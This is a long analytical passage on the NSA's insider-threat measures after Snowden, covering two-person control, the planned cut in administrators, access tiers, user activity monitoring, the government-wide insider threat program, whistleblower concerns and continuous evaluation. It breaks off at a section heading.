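Security specialists in 2013 mostly thought the rule was worth the expense. Dave Frymier, chief information security officer at the technology company Unisys, told Route Fifty that it was expensive but one of the better solutions, and that he wondered why the NSA had not been doing it all along. Schneier also considered it effective and expensive. He thought the NSA could easily implement it while working out what it really had to do, but this proved too optimistic, at least for the machine rooms.

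The number of extra staff that two-person control requires depends mainly on how much work the rule covers. Suppose 1,000 administrators each spend 5 percent of their time on tasks that need a partner. Providing the partners would take the equivalent of 50 additional full-time administrators. If the rule covered everything administrators do, it would take 1,000. On these figures, Anderson's promise that administrators would do nothing alone would require twenty times as many extra staff as a rule limited to machine rooms and data transfers.

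The effect of delays is harder to measure. If a server fails at night and only one authorised person is on site, he must either wait or break the rule. An agency can let him go in alone and have someone review his work in the morning, but an insider could exploit this exception by waiting for an emergency or causing one. Login checks can cause similar but smaller problems. At the NSA's liaison office in Ottawa, inspectors found no spare tokens for the extra login step, so an employee who lost one might be unable to work until a replacement came.

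These pressures probably explain much of the NSA's record. People notice an outage immediately but may never learn that someone entered a machine room alone. Each shortcut saves a few minutes and usually has no visible consequence. The inspectors' repeated finding is what one would expect if staff and managers took such shortcuts thousands of times. It suggests that an agency adopting the rule should budget for regular unannounced checks as well as for the second person.

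Cheaper controls can provide some of the same protection. An agency can grant privileges for a particular task and withdraw them afterwards, and it can log what administrators do. Both have limits. Administrators can often alter logs, and people tend to read them only after something has gone wrong. Anderson acknowledged, in remarks quoted in Techdirt's *NSA Admits Lots Of People Could Have Done What Snowden Did*, that the NSA had designed no alert for an administrator removing documents. He said the agency would change this and lock people out of the networks if they took data without authorisation. Such an alert would complement a human witness well, because a witness can get bored and stop paying attention, while software can't judge whether a stated reason makes sense.

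The case for requiring two people is strong for transfers to removable media, because most staff rarely need to make one, the event is easy to define, and a single unauthorised transfer can do enormous damage. The case is good but weaker for machine rooms, because so much administration happens remotely. For ordinary administrative work, the rule seems to demand too much staff time, unless a second person can approve selected commands through software without sitting beside the first. Some AI developers now require this kind of approval for access to model weights. The NSA had another reason to be selective, because it was asking its administrators to work in pairs while promising to cut their number by 90 percent.

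## The announced cut in system administrators

On 18 June 2013 Alexander told the House Intelligence Committee that the NSA had "on the order of 1,000 system administrators" and that most of them were contractors. The Washington Times reported the less tentative figure of "more than 1,000". When Representative Jan Schakowsky asked whether there were more, he said the agency was still counting and promised her an accurate number. The agency had so many contractors because it had outsourced much of its computer work about 14 years earlier. According to DVIDS's *NSA Director*, a Defense Department news report, he told senators that other parts of the government were in the same position.

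Seven weeks later, at a cybersecurity conference in New York, Alexander said the NSA was "reducing our system administrators by about 90 percent", though "not fast enough". He said the agency had people transferring data and securing networks when machines would probably do it better. According to the Reuters report of the speech, which Equipo Nizkor reposted as *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access* (2013), the effort began before Snowden's leaks and the NSA accelerated it after them.

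According to The Washington Times (2013), the cut would happen "in coming years", with no deadline. Alexander did not give a starting figure either, and the NSA finished counting its administrators only in the month of the announcement, according to its own records. If he was starting from the 1,000 administrators he had mentioned in June, about 100 would remain.

It was also unclear what would happen to the other 900. Dark Reading's *NSA Cuts 90% Of System Admin Jobs* (2013) reports that the NSA did not immediately answer when asked whether they would be laid off or given other duties. But TechWell's *NSA Automating Systems Administrator Jobs after Security Leak* (2013) quotes Alexander as saying the new systems would allow administrators "to do other functions". So the plan may have been for many of them to keep their jobs and lose only their administrator access.

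### The move to a shared cloud

The cut depended on replacing the NSA's many separate systems with a private cloud, a large pool of similar machines that software can set up and manage centrally. TechWell explained that an employee who needed a server previously filled in paperwork and waited for a board to approve it. The cloud could install and configure a server automatically.

Alexander had been promoting this plan since at least 2011. In eWeek's *U.S. Counts on the Cloud to Boost Cyber-Security* (2011), he said the NSA had already reduced its help desks from 900 to 450 in a pilot and eventually wanted only two. He expected to save 30 to 50 percent of the agency's computing budget and to move staff from running systems to defending them. The NSA and the Defense Department had 15,000 "enclaves", small networks each behind its own firewall, and administrators could see little of what happened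 inside them. (These are probably the 15,000 "sites" that he said in July 2013 he had to fix.) He was mainly concerned about outside hackers in 2011, but after Snowden he presented the same plan as a defence against insiders.

The NSA's move to the cloud ran late. In November 2011 the agency expected to move all its databases there by the end of that year. But in AFCEA's *Committed to Cloud Computing*, an interview given some months after the leaks, Anderson said the agency was still storing data in both the cloud and the older systems. The NSA didn't move users off three of its biggest old repositories until the spring of 2015, according to Defense One's *How the NSA Is Using the Cloud To Thwart the Next Snowden* (2015). It needed people to look after both systems in the meantime, so any cut in administrators probably ran late too.

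By then NSA officials were talking less about the number of administrators and more about what each person could see. The agency tagged each piece of data to show where it came from and who could see it, and the cloud hid it from everyone else. Government Executive's *Managing The Deluge* (2014) reported that these limits applied to administrators as well as analysts, and that the NSA monitored both. Anderson acknowledged to Defense One that putting data in one place "potentially gives insiders the opportunity to steal more". He thought the tags and automatic alerts outweighed this risk and said the system "would have prevented what Mr. Snowden did". But the system was his own project, and in 2016 the Pentagon's auditors found that the NSA still did not monitor everyone with privileged access.

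The NSA is not known to have confirmed that it made the 90 percent cut. The closest thing to a confirmation came in 2017, when FCW reported that the NSA had "culled" its administrators. FCW was summarising the Pentagon's audit, but the public text of the audit says only that the NSA counted its administrators and withdrew privileged access from users who did not need it. It does not mention a 90 percent target or show that the number of administrators fell.

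### Headcount and reach

An agency can employ fewer administrators, withdraw privileged access from people who keep their jobs, or keep the same number of people and limit how much data each person's account can open. The second option also covers engineers and others who are not administrators but have collected extra permissions over the years. Alexander's announcement was about the number of administrators, but Snowden did so much damage largely because of how much data his account could open.

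Suppose each administrator has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stealing data over some period, and that their decisions are independent. (All the figures in this example are invented.) With *n* administrators, the chance of at least one thief is

1 − 0.999^*n*

If each administrator independently had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 percent with 1,000 administrators and about 10 percent with 100. That is a large reduction, but a 10 percent chance of another leak like Snowden's would still worry most agencies.

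Suppose the agency keeps all 1,000 administrators but sorts them into tiers. In the lowest tier, 900 people can each reach 1 percent of the data. Another 90 can each reach 10 percent, and the top 10 can reach everything. The chance of at least one thief is still 63 percent, but the average administrator can reach only 2.8 percent of the data. The last column of the table is the expected number of thieves multiplied by the average share of the data each can take, so one theft of all the data counts as 1.

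| Arrangement (invented figures) | Administrators | Chance of at least one thief | Average reach | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 63% | 100% | 1 |
| 90 percent cut | 100 | 10% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Tiers | 1,000 | 63% | 2.8% | 0.028 |
| Cut and tiers | 100 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.0028 |

On these figures, tiers reduce the expected loss more than three times as much as the cut does, and the chance that someone steals everything falls to about 1 percent, because only ten people could reach all of it. The result depends on how little data the lower tiers can reach. If the average administrator could still reach 10 percent of the data, tiers and the cut would reduce the expected loss equally.

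Alan Kessler, the chief executive of the data security company Vormetric, made the same point to Dark Reading in 2013. He said that the number of administrators mattered less than what they could do, "because it only takes one". His company had a commercial interest in the subject, but he was right that a smaller group of administrators could still include one who leaks.

A cut can also give the remaining administrators access to more data. Suppose an agency replaces 1,000 administrators, who each look after a tenth of the data, with 100 who each look after all of it. If one administrator in 1,000 is a thief, the expected number of thieves falls from 1 to 0.1, but each can take ten times as much. Thefts become rarer and larger, and the expected loss stays the same. A reader of Schneier's blog predicted this outcome in August 2013, and it is a real danger if an agency cuts staff without also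 dividing up access.

The announcement may have made theft more likely until the cuts took effect. Kevin Poulsen, an editor at Wired, joked that the NSA would turn 90 percent of its administrators into "disgruntled former employees". If the prospect of losing their jobs doubled each person's chance of stealing to 2 in 1,000, the chance of at least one thief among 1,000 administrators would rise from 63 to 86 percent. An agency can limit this risk by removing people's access on the day it tells them they will lose their jobs, but this is hard when the director announces the plan years ahead.

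Even with tiers, someone in a low tier can borrow a colleague's credentials, as Snowden did, and someone determined to steal may apply for a job in the top tier. An agency therefore needs to keep the top tier small and watch it closely. In the example, the ten people in the top tier account for more than a third of the expected loss.

### What the auditors found

The NSA set up tiers of this kind in December 2014. The Department of Defense Inspector General describes a three-tier pyramid of administrators that followed requirements from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The government has redacted what each tier could do, but the audit's glossary lists a separate category of "limited administrators", who use privileged access only on standalone systems. Such an administrator could misuse one machine but could not search colleagues' network drives as Snowden did.

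The auditors rated the model effective after checking that it had levels of access, that a written policy defined them, and that the NSA had a process for approving people. These checks show that the levels existed. The public text omits how much data an administrator could reach before and after the change, so nobody outside the government can tell how far the NSA moved along the scale in the table.

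The auditors had much more trouble finding out how many people had privileged access. In June 2013, shortly after the breach, the NSA gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a figure for its privileged users. Officials told the auditors that the figure came from a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had. They also could not support the baseline they had used.

Between July and September 2013 the NSA withdrew privileged access from one group of users and required them to email a justification to get it back. The deputy chief information officer said the agency had removed the access "arbitrarily" but had considered each request before restoring it. Several users confirmed to the auditors that they had gone through this process. The remaining privileged users did not have to reapply.

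Making people reapply is a sensible way to find out who needs access, because many will not ask for permissions they never use. The auditors accepted that this had given the NSA a baseline. The NSA should then have begun reducing the number, but it reported the baseline itself as a reduction. It recorded the work as complete in July, when people still had until September to ask for their access back.

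The number of privileged users then rose. The auditors pieced together the numbers from emails that begin in March 2014. Their timeline, which runs to May 2016, shows a "continued and consistent increase" after people began to re-enrol. The government has redacted every figure, so the size of the increase is not publicly known. Some of it may be people regaining access they needed.

This is evidence against a 90 percent cut in administrators, but not proof. Administrators are only some of the privileged users, so their number could have fallen while others gained access. The NSA may also have removed many people in the summer of 2013, before the emails begin. However, Alexander had said the cut would take years, and the number of privileged users was growing in those years. If the NSA did cut its administrators by 90 percent, it must have given privileged access to an even larger number of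 other people.

The count of data transfer agents followed a similar course. In January 2014, because its old list was corrupted, the NSA required everyone who wanted the role to apply for it. By March it had a usable number, which it reported as a reduction from its earlier guess. The measure was titled as a reduction in the number of agents, but the deputy chief information officer later told the auditors that its aim had only ever been to overhaul how the NSA identified and vetted them.

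The audit reports a steady increase in approved agents from March 2014 to September 2014 and again to March 2015. These figures may be misleading, because a note calls each one "a cumulative total". If the NSA added new approvals without subtracting people who had left the role, the total could only go up. The auditors apparently did not read it that way, since they concluded that the NSA "continued to consistently increase" the number of agents. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes a news report that the agency had failed to "meaningfully reduce" either group, which could suggest a small reduction, but the audit found none.

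More data transfer agents need not mean more theft if the NSA checks what they carry. In its second audit, in 2017, DoD OIG recommended that the agency identify its most sensitive data transfer locations and carry out random inspections at entrances, starting with the riskiest places. An unredacted heading indicates that the NSA had performed fewer of these inspections since starting its newer security program. The public version of the audit gives no later count of agents or privileged users.

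### Who controls the automation

In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, Schneier (2013) doubted that anyone could automate 90 percent of an administrator's job, or that doing so would improve security. He argued that computer systems need trusted people to run them, and that some of those people will become whistleblowers. Two weeks later, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, he called limiting the number of trusted people "the best defense" and gave Alexander credit for trying, "albeit too late". The two posts differ in tone but are compatible, because an agency can need some trusted people and still be safer with fewer.

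Automating much of the routine work was probably realistic. One of Schneier's readers described a project in which less than three pages of instructions generated about two hundred pages of settings for 42 workstations and 7 routers. Another said one administrator with modern tools could look after hundreds or even thousands of servers. Repairs and unexpected faults are harder to automate, so a 90 percent cut may have been too ambitious.

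Automation would also have made Snowden's bulk copying easier to notice, because software would have done the routine transfers that disguised it.

But automation gives a lot of power to whoever writes and runs the scripts. A script that manages a thousand servers needs privileged access to all of them, so someone who can change it can add a line that copies files or creates a secret account on every one. Another reader pointed out that the automation team might not need to log in to each machine, but that most of the tools would let them run any command they liked. A member of that team could have more reach than a traditional administrator who looked after a few servers.

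The people who control the scripts may not count as administrators either. If the NSA had cut its 1,000 administrators to 100 but let 60 software developers change the scripts (again, invented figures), it could truthfully have reported a 90 percent cut. But 160 people would have had the power to steal, and the chance of at least one thief would have been about 15 percent instead of 10. To know whether a cut has worked, an agency has to count everyone who can make a privileged change, along with any software that can make one by itself, such as an AI agent with administrator rights.

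Scripts have a big advantage over typed commands because a second person can read each change and quickly approve it before it runs. Someone still has to run the approval system, so Schneier is right that the need for trust doesn't disappear, but fewer people can do serious harm alone.

The NSA may have planned something similar. Anderson told AFCEA that it was establishing a "two-stage administration process" that would log all administrative work and remove "the ability to act unilaterally", which sounds like requiring a second person to approve remote work. However, the Pentagon's auditors define two-stage authentication as requiring administrators to use at least two separate sources of authentication, such as a password and a token, and one person can supply both. Either the NSA had a second system that remains secret, or the control it built was narrower than the one Anderson described.

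## Activity monitoring and the government-wide insider threat program

Even if an agency cuts its administrators to a minimum, some can still copy files, so it also needs to know what they do. User activity monitoring records and analyses what identified people do on a computer system. It is one part of an insider threat program, which every US agency with access to classified information must now have.

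In October 2011, several months before Snowden moved to Hawaii, President Barack Obama ordered these programs because of Manning's leak to WikiLeaks. People often describe them as a response to Snowden, but his disclosures pushed agencies to carry out an order they already had.

### The order and the standards

Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011. In a fact sheet that day, the White House traced the order to the work of a committee formed after the WikiLeaks disclosures. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), a catalogue of security controls from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), also dates the order to 2011, followed by detailed standards in 2012 and another White House memo in 2014.

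The confusion about dates probably arose because few people noticed the order when it appeared. FedSmith's *Federal Employees and the Insider Threat to National Security* (2013) said that Obama had issued it "without significant publicity" and that journalists had only recently begun writing about it. The standards were also hard to find. In November 2012 the White House press office released only the president's covering memo, *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012). According to beSpacific's *National Insider Threat Policy*, the government released the policy itself later, after someone had obtained it independently.

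*Executive Order 13587* (2011) requires every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to appoint a senior official to oversee how it shares and protects classified information, run a program to detect and prevent insider threats, assess its own compliance every year, and let outside assessors check that compliance. These requirements extend well beyond the intelligence agencies. The Department of Commerce, for example, has an "insider risk program" based on the order.

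Obama also created an interagency body, now called the National Insider Threat Task Force, to write the standards, help agencies meet them and assess whether they had. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence chair it jointly, and its staff come from the FBI, the national counterintelligence office and other agencies. Obama made the Secretary of Defense and the director of the NSA jointly responsible for setting technical safeguards for classified networks across the government. Alexander, as NSA director, had therefore shared that responsibility for at least six months when Snowden began copying files from the NSA's networks.

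The National Insider Threat Task Force had a year to issue its standards and took about six weeks longer. It later added them to its *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), a collection that defines an insider threat as the threat that someone will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. Agencies must monitor activity on classified networks, train all cleared employees within 30 days of their starting and every year afterwards, and combine information from different offices for analysis.

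Agencies had 180 days to establish their programs. If the period began on the date of the president's memo, the deadline was 20 May 2013, the day after Snowden flew to Hong Kong. An agency that established its program on that date would have been too late to stop him.

### What changed after Snowden

On 19 July 2013, six weeks after the first Snowden stories, the White House sent agencies a memo about complying with the policy. It then ordered a 45-day review of what else to do. Lisa Monaco, Obama's adviser on homeland security and counterterrorism, sent the results to 16 senior officials in February 2014. Her *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures* (White House, 2014) reported that the reviewers concluded technical fixes alone could not fully stop a determined insider.

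Many of her measures correspond to the failures in Hawaii. Agencies had to review whether each privileged user still needed access, and to remove particularly sensitive material from wikis and other shared sites that were too widely accessible. A second person had to review and approve most transfers from classified networks to removable media, except for encrypted backups and similar approved processes. Agencies also had to avoid letting anyone enter particularly sensitive locations alone. The NSA's two-person controls had become policy for the rest of the government, at least on paper, while the NSA was still struggling to apply them in its own machine rooms.

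Two of the measures concerned the monitoring of administrators, and both were due by 31 December 2014. Agencies had to store records of privileged users' activity where those users could not reach them, and log everyone who opened the records. Insider threat program staff had to analyse the records regularly. Monaco told agencies that did not yet have an insider threat team to use an independent audit group for the time being. She evidently expected some agencies to lack a team, nine months after the deadline for having a program.

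Contractors came under the policy in two stages. The 2012 standards counted contractors as employees, so an agency had to monitor someone like Snowden when he used its classified networks, but the companies that employed such people did not yet need their own programs. *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, a notice from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees many cleared companies, warned them that a requirement was coming. The requirement came on 18 May 2016, almost three years after the leaks, in a change to the manual that governs how contractors handle secrets. Bureauify's *Insider Threat Program Requirements for Government Contractors*, a commercial guide, notes that the rule is now part of federal regulations and that DCSA checks compliance during its security reviews.

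The delay mattered because the employer and the agency each have only part of the information needed to judge whether someone is a risk. An employer knows things about its staff that the agency may not, such as a dispute over pay or a planned resignation, while the agency can see what they do on its network.

### What the software records

Agencies had long kept audit logs, which list events such as logins, file deletions, printing, copying to external devices and changes to a user's privileges. A log can show that a user opened 3,000 files and when, but it doesn't usually show what the files contained or what the user wrote to others about them.

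User activity monitoring fills in this detail. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), an agency must be able to do five things on every computer that holds or reaches national security information, including computers with no network connection:

- record keystrokes
- capture the full content of applications, including emails, chats, and data that a user imports or exports
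- capture what is on the screen
- "shadow" files, which means following a document even if someone renames or moves it
- set triggers that send an alert when a user does something specified in advance

The task force says audit logs alone are not an adequate substitute for activity monitoring, however well an agency analyses them. It lets agencies combine several tools instead of buying one comprehensive product. Some agencies can watch a user's screen as near-live video.

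These capabilities would have recorded much more of Snowden's activity than the Hawaii logs that the House committee described. An analyst suspicious of his overfull network drive could have looked at the files he was collecting and what he was typing to collect them. But monitoring helps only if a trigger or a person directs attention to the right user, and the NSA's existing alerts had not.

Monitoring also has gaps. The standards do not require it on unclassified networks, although some agencies do it there. Monitoring software cannot detect someone memorising a document or photographing the screen. The task force also acknowledges that agencies have had difficulty installing the software on some parts of their networks, especially those for sensitive mission systems and special access programs. Those parts hold some of the information that most needs protection, and special access programs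 restrict information more tightly than an ordinary Top Secret clearance does.

Monitoring is also difficult because many agencies use classified networks that belong to someone else. The agency that runs the network must install the monitoring software and agree in writing to share the results, because the agency using the network has no authority to install software on it. Agencies often misunderstand who is responsible. For example, an agency that supplies only the cables and connections between two classified networks may be unable to see activity on either, but the agencies using those connections may assume that it does the monitoring.

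### From an alert to a decision

Suppose an administrator copies 6,000 files to an external drive at 10 p.m. (This example and its figures are invented.) A program on his computer reports the copying to a central server. The server sends an alert because the agency has set it to flag anyone who copies more than 1,000 files to an external device outside working hours.

An analyst first checks whether the alert has an innocent explanation. She looks at the files and screen captures and asks whether anyone approved the transfer. If it was a scheduled backup, she records that and closes the alert. In this case she finds no approval.

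The analyst then needs to know more about the person. Most agencies do this through a "hub", a team that collects information from several offices. Personnel records show his job, his supervisor and whether he has resigned. These facts often clear him, for example if he changed jobs last week and is moving his work. The security office can supply his foreign travel and contacts, polygraph results, financial disclosures and a record of which buildings he has entered. Some programs also use border-crossing, credit and arrest records from outside the agency.

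Some of this information does not reach the analyst automatically. The senior official in charge of the program may have to request particularly sensitive records, such as those of law enforcement or the inspector general. The agency's lawyers advise on what the analyst can collect and how, because a careless inquiry could taint evidence that prosecutors need later.

If these checks do not resolve the concern, the hub can open a preliminary inquiry, using its own staff or trained investigators from another office. The inquiry may end with no action or with a referral to the personnel office, the security office or an employee assistance program. If the person under inquiry appears to be passing secrets to a foreign power, the agency refers the case to the FBI under Section 811 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 1995. The hub must document what it found and did, and most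 agencies follow the case to learn whether the alert was justified.

A hub that combined records in this way could have connected four facts about Snowden: the CIA's entry about him in the clearance database, his quarrel with a manager, his full drive and, from building access records, his after-hours visits to his old workplace. Each fact had a possible innocent explanation, but together they would have justified a closer look. These facts are much easier to pick out in hindsight than they would have been at the time, when the hub would also have held facts about thousands of other people.

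Agencies can meet the government-wide minimum standard just by having representatives of different offices bring paper files to a meeting and discuss the case. That may be enough to investigate a slow deterioration in someone's behaviour, but Snowden flew to Hong Kong four days after asking for medical leave, so a group that met once a month would probably have missed him.

### Why most alerts are false

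People who steal data are so rare that even accurate software will mostly flag honest users. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency monitors 100,000 users for a year, and 10 of them are stealing data. If the software flags 90 percent of the thieves and 1 percent of the honest users, it will flag 9 thieves and about 1,000 honest users.

Let *t* be the proportion of users who are thieves, *d* the probability that the software flags a thief, and *f* the probability that it flags an honest user. The probability that a flagged user is a thief is

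*dt* / (*dt* + *f*(1 − *t*))

With *t* = 0.0001, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, this is about 0.009, or 1 in 112. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99 percent of the time, so analysts have little incentive to read alerts carefully.

The table shows how the result changes if the agency improves the software or watches a smaller group.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Thieves flagged | Honest users flagged | Chance that a flagged user is a thief |
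|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Software catches every thief | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1 percent | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Only 1,000 administrators watched, 5 of them thieves | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |

Reducing false alarms makes each alert much more likely to identify a real thief, whereas detecting every thief barely changes that likelihood. But a threshold high enough to avoid flagging honest users will usually miss more thieves too. If the agency raises its threshold from 1,000 files a night to 10,000, a patient thief can take 9,000 a night without triggering an alert.

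A second check by an analyst helps more. If the review keeps 90 percent of the flagged thieves and clears 95 percent of the flagged honest users, about 8 thieves and 50 honest people remain, so roughly one in seven is a thief. That is a reasonable basis for a discreet inquiry, though not for an accusation. This estimate assumes that the review relies on different evidence from the original alert. To find the 8 thieves, analysts would also have to look into the records of around 1,000 innocent people.

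The staff time needed to check alerts depends heavily on the period the false-alarm rate covers. At four hours per alert, checking 1,009 alerts a year would occupy about two full-time analysts. If the software flags 1 percent of honest users every week, the agency will have around 52,000 false alarms a year and need more than 100 analysts. A claimed "1 percent false-alarm rate" is therefore close to useless without the period.

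The task force has noticed this problem but gives no numbers. It warns in its guide that too much irrelevant data can hide important details, and reports that more advanced programs use statistical reviews to remove triggers that don't work.

### Watching the administrators and the analysts

The last row of the table supports giving administrators more attention than other users. They can do more damage, and monitoring a smaller group with a higher proportion of thieves produces more useful alerts. But ordinary administration often looks like theft. If the software wrongly flags 20 percent of the honest administrators in the example instead of 1 percent, it produces 199 false alarms, and only about 1 flagged administrator in 45 is a thief. That is still better than 1 in 112, but the advantage is much smaller than the table suggests. Agencies can improve the odds by making administrators record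 the reason for large transfers, so that analysts can check it.

An administrator may also be able to switch off the monitoring or delete its records, so Monaco told agencies to store the records out of administrators' reach. The task force similarly recommends that only a few people know exactly what sets off an alert, and that they keep this especially from the chief information officer's staff. These staff install and maintain the monitoring software, but they are also monitored by it and include more privileged users than any other group.

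This arrangement protects the triggers better than the software. Someone who installs the software may be able to break it, and a fault on one computer may look like an accident. An agency should therefore have an alert go off when a computer stops reporting. The government already requires agencies to log the disabling of an audit mechanism.

The analysts also need to be monitored, because they can read other people's messages and personnel files, and recorded keystrokes may contain passwords. A dishonest analyst could use this data to do what Snowden did with less effort. The standards require agencies to restrict access to monitoring data, train the staff who use it, and arrange reviews by cleared officials appointed by the agency head. According to the task force's guide, most agencies also make these staff sign non-disclosure agreements, and some keep the data on a separate network.

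Only "several" programs have gone further by having supervisors, colleagues or outside staff review what analysts do. The task force presents this as a good practice, not a requirement. Requiring it would be sensible, because without such review an analyst looking through a colleague's messages out of curiosity would look much like one doing her job.

### Missed deadlines

Monaco sent her instructions to the NSA among other agencies, so it should have been reviewing its administrators' activity by the end of 2014. In 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA's monitoring was still incomplete and called for automated monitoring of all system and network administrators, with a schedule and a way to measure progress. The government has redacted most of this part of the audit, and the NSA may have been reviewing some administrators' logs by other means. The NSA had identified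 the need for such monitoring in its own forty measures and had more technical expertise than almost any other agency, so if it was late, smaller agencies probably found the job at least as hard.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Defense Department's insider threat programs in 2015. According to the full title of its report, excerpted in *GAO on Insider Threats*, the department should strengthen the programs' management and guidance.

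Progress elsewhere was slow. In 2018 the task force published a "maturity framework" for agencies that wanted to go beyond the minimum standards. In an accompanying FAQ, it explained why it was doing so when many agencies had not yet fully met the minimum, more than five years after the original deadline. In a chart of the standards, ODNI (2021) still listed monitoring at least one classified network separately from monitoring all of them, presumably to recognise agencies that monitored only some of their networks.

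By 2024 the task force had assessed the progress of more than 97 departments and agencies. Its guide does not give the number that met all 26 standards, and describes getting every agency to the minimum as "just the first step". Full compliance would not show that a program works, because most of the standards concern whether an agency has a policy, a trained team or a particular technical capability, and an agency could have all of these and still fail to detect a theft.

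### The task force in 2025 and 2026

The task force belongs to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which is part of ODNI. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would cut ODNI's workforce by more than 40 percent, according to Federal News Network's *ODNI reforms to disband cyber threat intel unit* (2025). The following month, *ODNI Planning Job Cuts at Intelligence Coordination Centers* (Collins, 2025) cited anonymous officials who said that the counterintelligence center had lost staff and that more cuts were coming. A reorganisation had already replaced the center's six senior and assistant directors with one acting director. The officials said that closing the center would require congressional approval, but that staff cuts could still severely limit its work.

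More cuts followed in June 2026, when an acting director removed roughly 50 ODNI staff within a week, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Another version of the story, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026), reported that staff on loan from other intelligence agencies were believed to have returned to them. This could directly affect the task force, because the 2011 order staffs it partly with people from other agencies.

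It is unclear how many people still work for the task force. An archived copy of its mission page, National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF)*, carries a notice that the website is no longer updated. This is weak evidence that the task force has closed, because agencies also archive pages when they redesign a website. Nothing public shows that the government has abolished the task force, though a president could do so by changing the order, without asking Congress.

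The Director of National Intelligence is still supposed to co-chair it, though he can send someone in his place. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the current director, Jay Clayton, also took charge of artificial intelligence policy at the White House in October 2026. That may leave him little time for insider threat standards.

Agencies must run their programs regardless of the task force's staffing, so monitoring would continue if the task force shrank. The independent assessments are more vulnerable to such cuts. Without them, the government would depend on agencies' self-assessments, which can be unreliable, as the NSA's reports on its own forty measures were.

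### Are whistleblowers insider threats?

Critics argue that these programs treat people who expose wrongdoing as if they were spies. *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying*, a Techdirt blog post from June 2013, made an early version of this argument about the two-person rule. It criticized the NSA for making life harder for the next whistleblower instead of fixing "the actual problem", the surveillance that Snowden had revealed.

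The same complaint applies to monitoring. The official definition of an insider threat includes unauthorised disclosure alongside espionage and terrorism, so it covers both a spy who sells a document and an employee who gives it to a journalist because he thinks it reveals a crime. Their activity may also look identical in the monitoring data, since both search for files outside their normal work and copy them.

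The government replies that it distinguishes between whistleblowing and leaking. A disclosure is lawful if it goes to someone the law allows to receive it, such as an inspector general. Obama's order forbids insider threat programs from trying to deter, detect or mitigate disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The standards require agencies to consult lawyers and civil liberties officials, and the task force suggests including whistleblower protection officials when setting up a program. The task force also advises training managers and employees to distinguish lawful reporting from unlawful leaking.

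These safeguards are meaningful but have two important weaknesses. The order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so an employee whom a program wrongly targets would have to rely on other laws. Monitoring software also captures emails and chats before anyone has decided whether they are protected. An employee writing to an inspector general on a classified network has signed an agreement acknowledging that the agency may monitor his activity there. He may reasonably worry that an analyst will read his complaint, even if the analyst is not allowed to act on it.

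The way hubs collect records adds to the problem. The task force's guide lists equal opportunity complaints among useful personnel records, along with disciplinary statements and mental health records. A complaint could help explain an employee's conflict with his manager, which might count in his favour. But employees may decide not to complain if they know the complaint could end up in an insider threat file. According to the guide, some programs also have a procedure for a more senior official to make the final decision when an inspector general refuses to hand over information. Other laws may limit what that official can order, but someone deciding whether to report misconduct is unlikely to know them.

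The concern that monitoring keeps people from reporting problems is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain because reports that are never made leave no record. Monitoring can also protect the public from the employees being monitored. One Techdirt reader pointed out that it makes it harder for employees to look up an ex in a surveillance database. An agency that collects as much private information as the NSA needs some way to catch this kind of abuse, and monitoring is probably the most practical one.

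Much of the disagreement is about whether the official channels are good enough. People who think inspectors general and congressional committees handle serious complaints properly will see little harm in detecting leaks to the press. Others, who think those channels failed to stop the surveillance programs Snowden exposed, will see such leaks as a last resort that should remain possible. The government's safeguards do not address this second view, because they protect only lawful disclosures, which do not include giving classified documents to journalists, as Snowden did.

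Agencies could do more for people who use the official channels. They could exclude messages to an inspector general from their monitoring triggers, require a lawyer's approval before an analyst opens one, and have someone outside the agency's management check the record of approvals. The outside check matters most when a complaint concerns the agency's leaders, because the head of the agency appoints the official who runs the insider threat program.

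## Continuous evaluation of people with clearances

Continuous evaluation uses software to check court, credit and other records automatically for everyone with a clearance, whether or not they have done anything suspicious. The software alerts a security office when it finds something that might affect a person's clearance, such as a debt or an arrest. Under the older system, the government investigated people thoroughly and then mostly left them alone for years.

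### The gap between investigations

Agencies used to repeat a cleared person's background investigation at fixed intervals, every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. Between investigations they typically collected no information about the person, according to Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler in *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security* (2013), a history from the Pentagon research centre that built the first automated system. If someone with a Secret clearance got into trouble at a random point in the cycle, an average of five years would pass before the next investigation, or longer if the agency was behind schedule.

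Fixed reinvestigation dates also helped people with something to hide. John Walker, who sold the Navy's code keys, retired because he expected to fail his next reinvestigation, then kept spying through accomplices who still had access. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer arrested in 1994 for selling the names of Soviet informants, had made three cash transactions large enough to require a report to the Treasury, but the CIA did not look into his unexplained wealth for years.

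In 1999 the Defense Department asked its researchers to plan a system that would search many databases between reinvestigations. The researchers named it the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) and began testing it on clearance holders in 2002. The department therefore had a working tool ten years before Snowden began copying files, but it was still running pilots in November 2013.

### Snowden's check and the Navy Yard shooting

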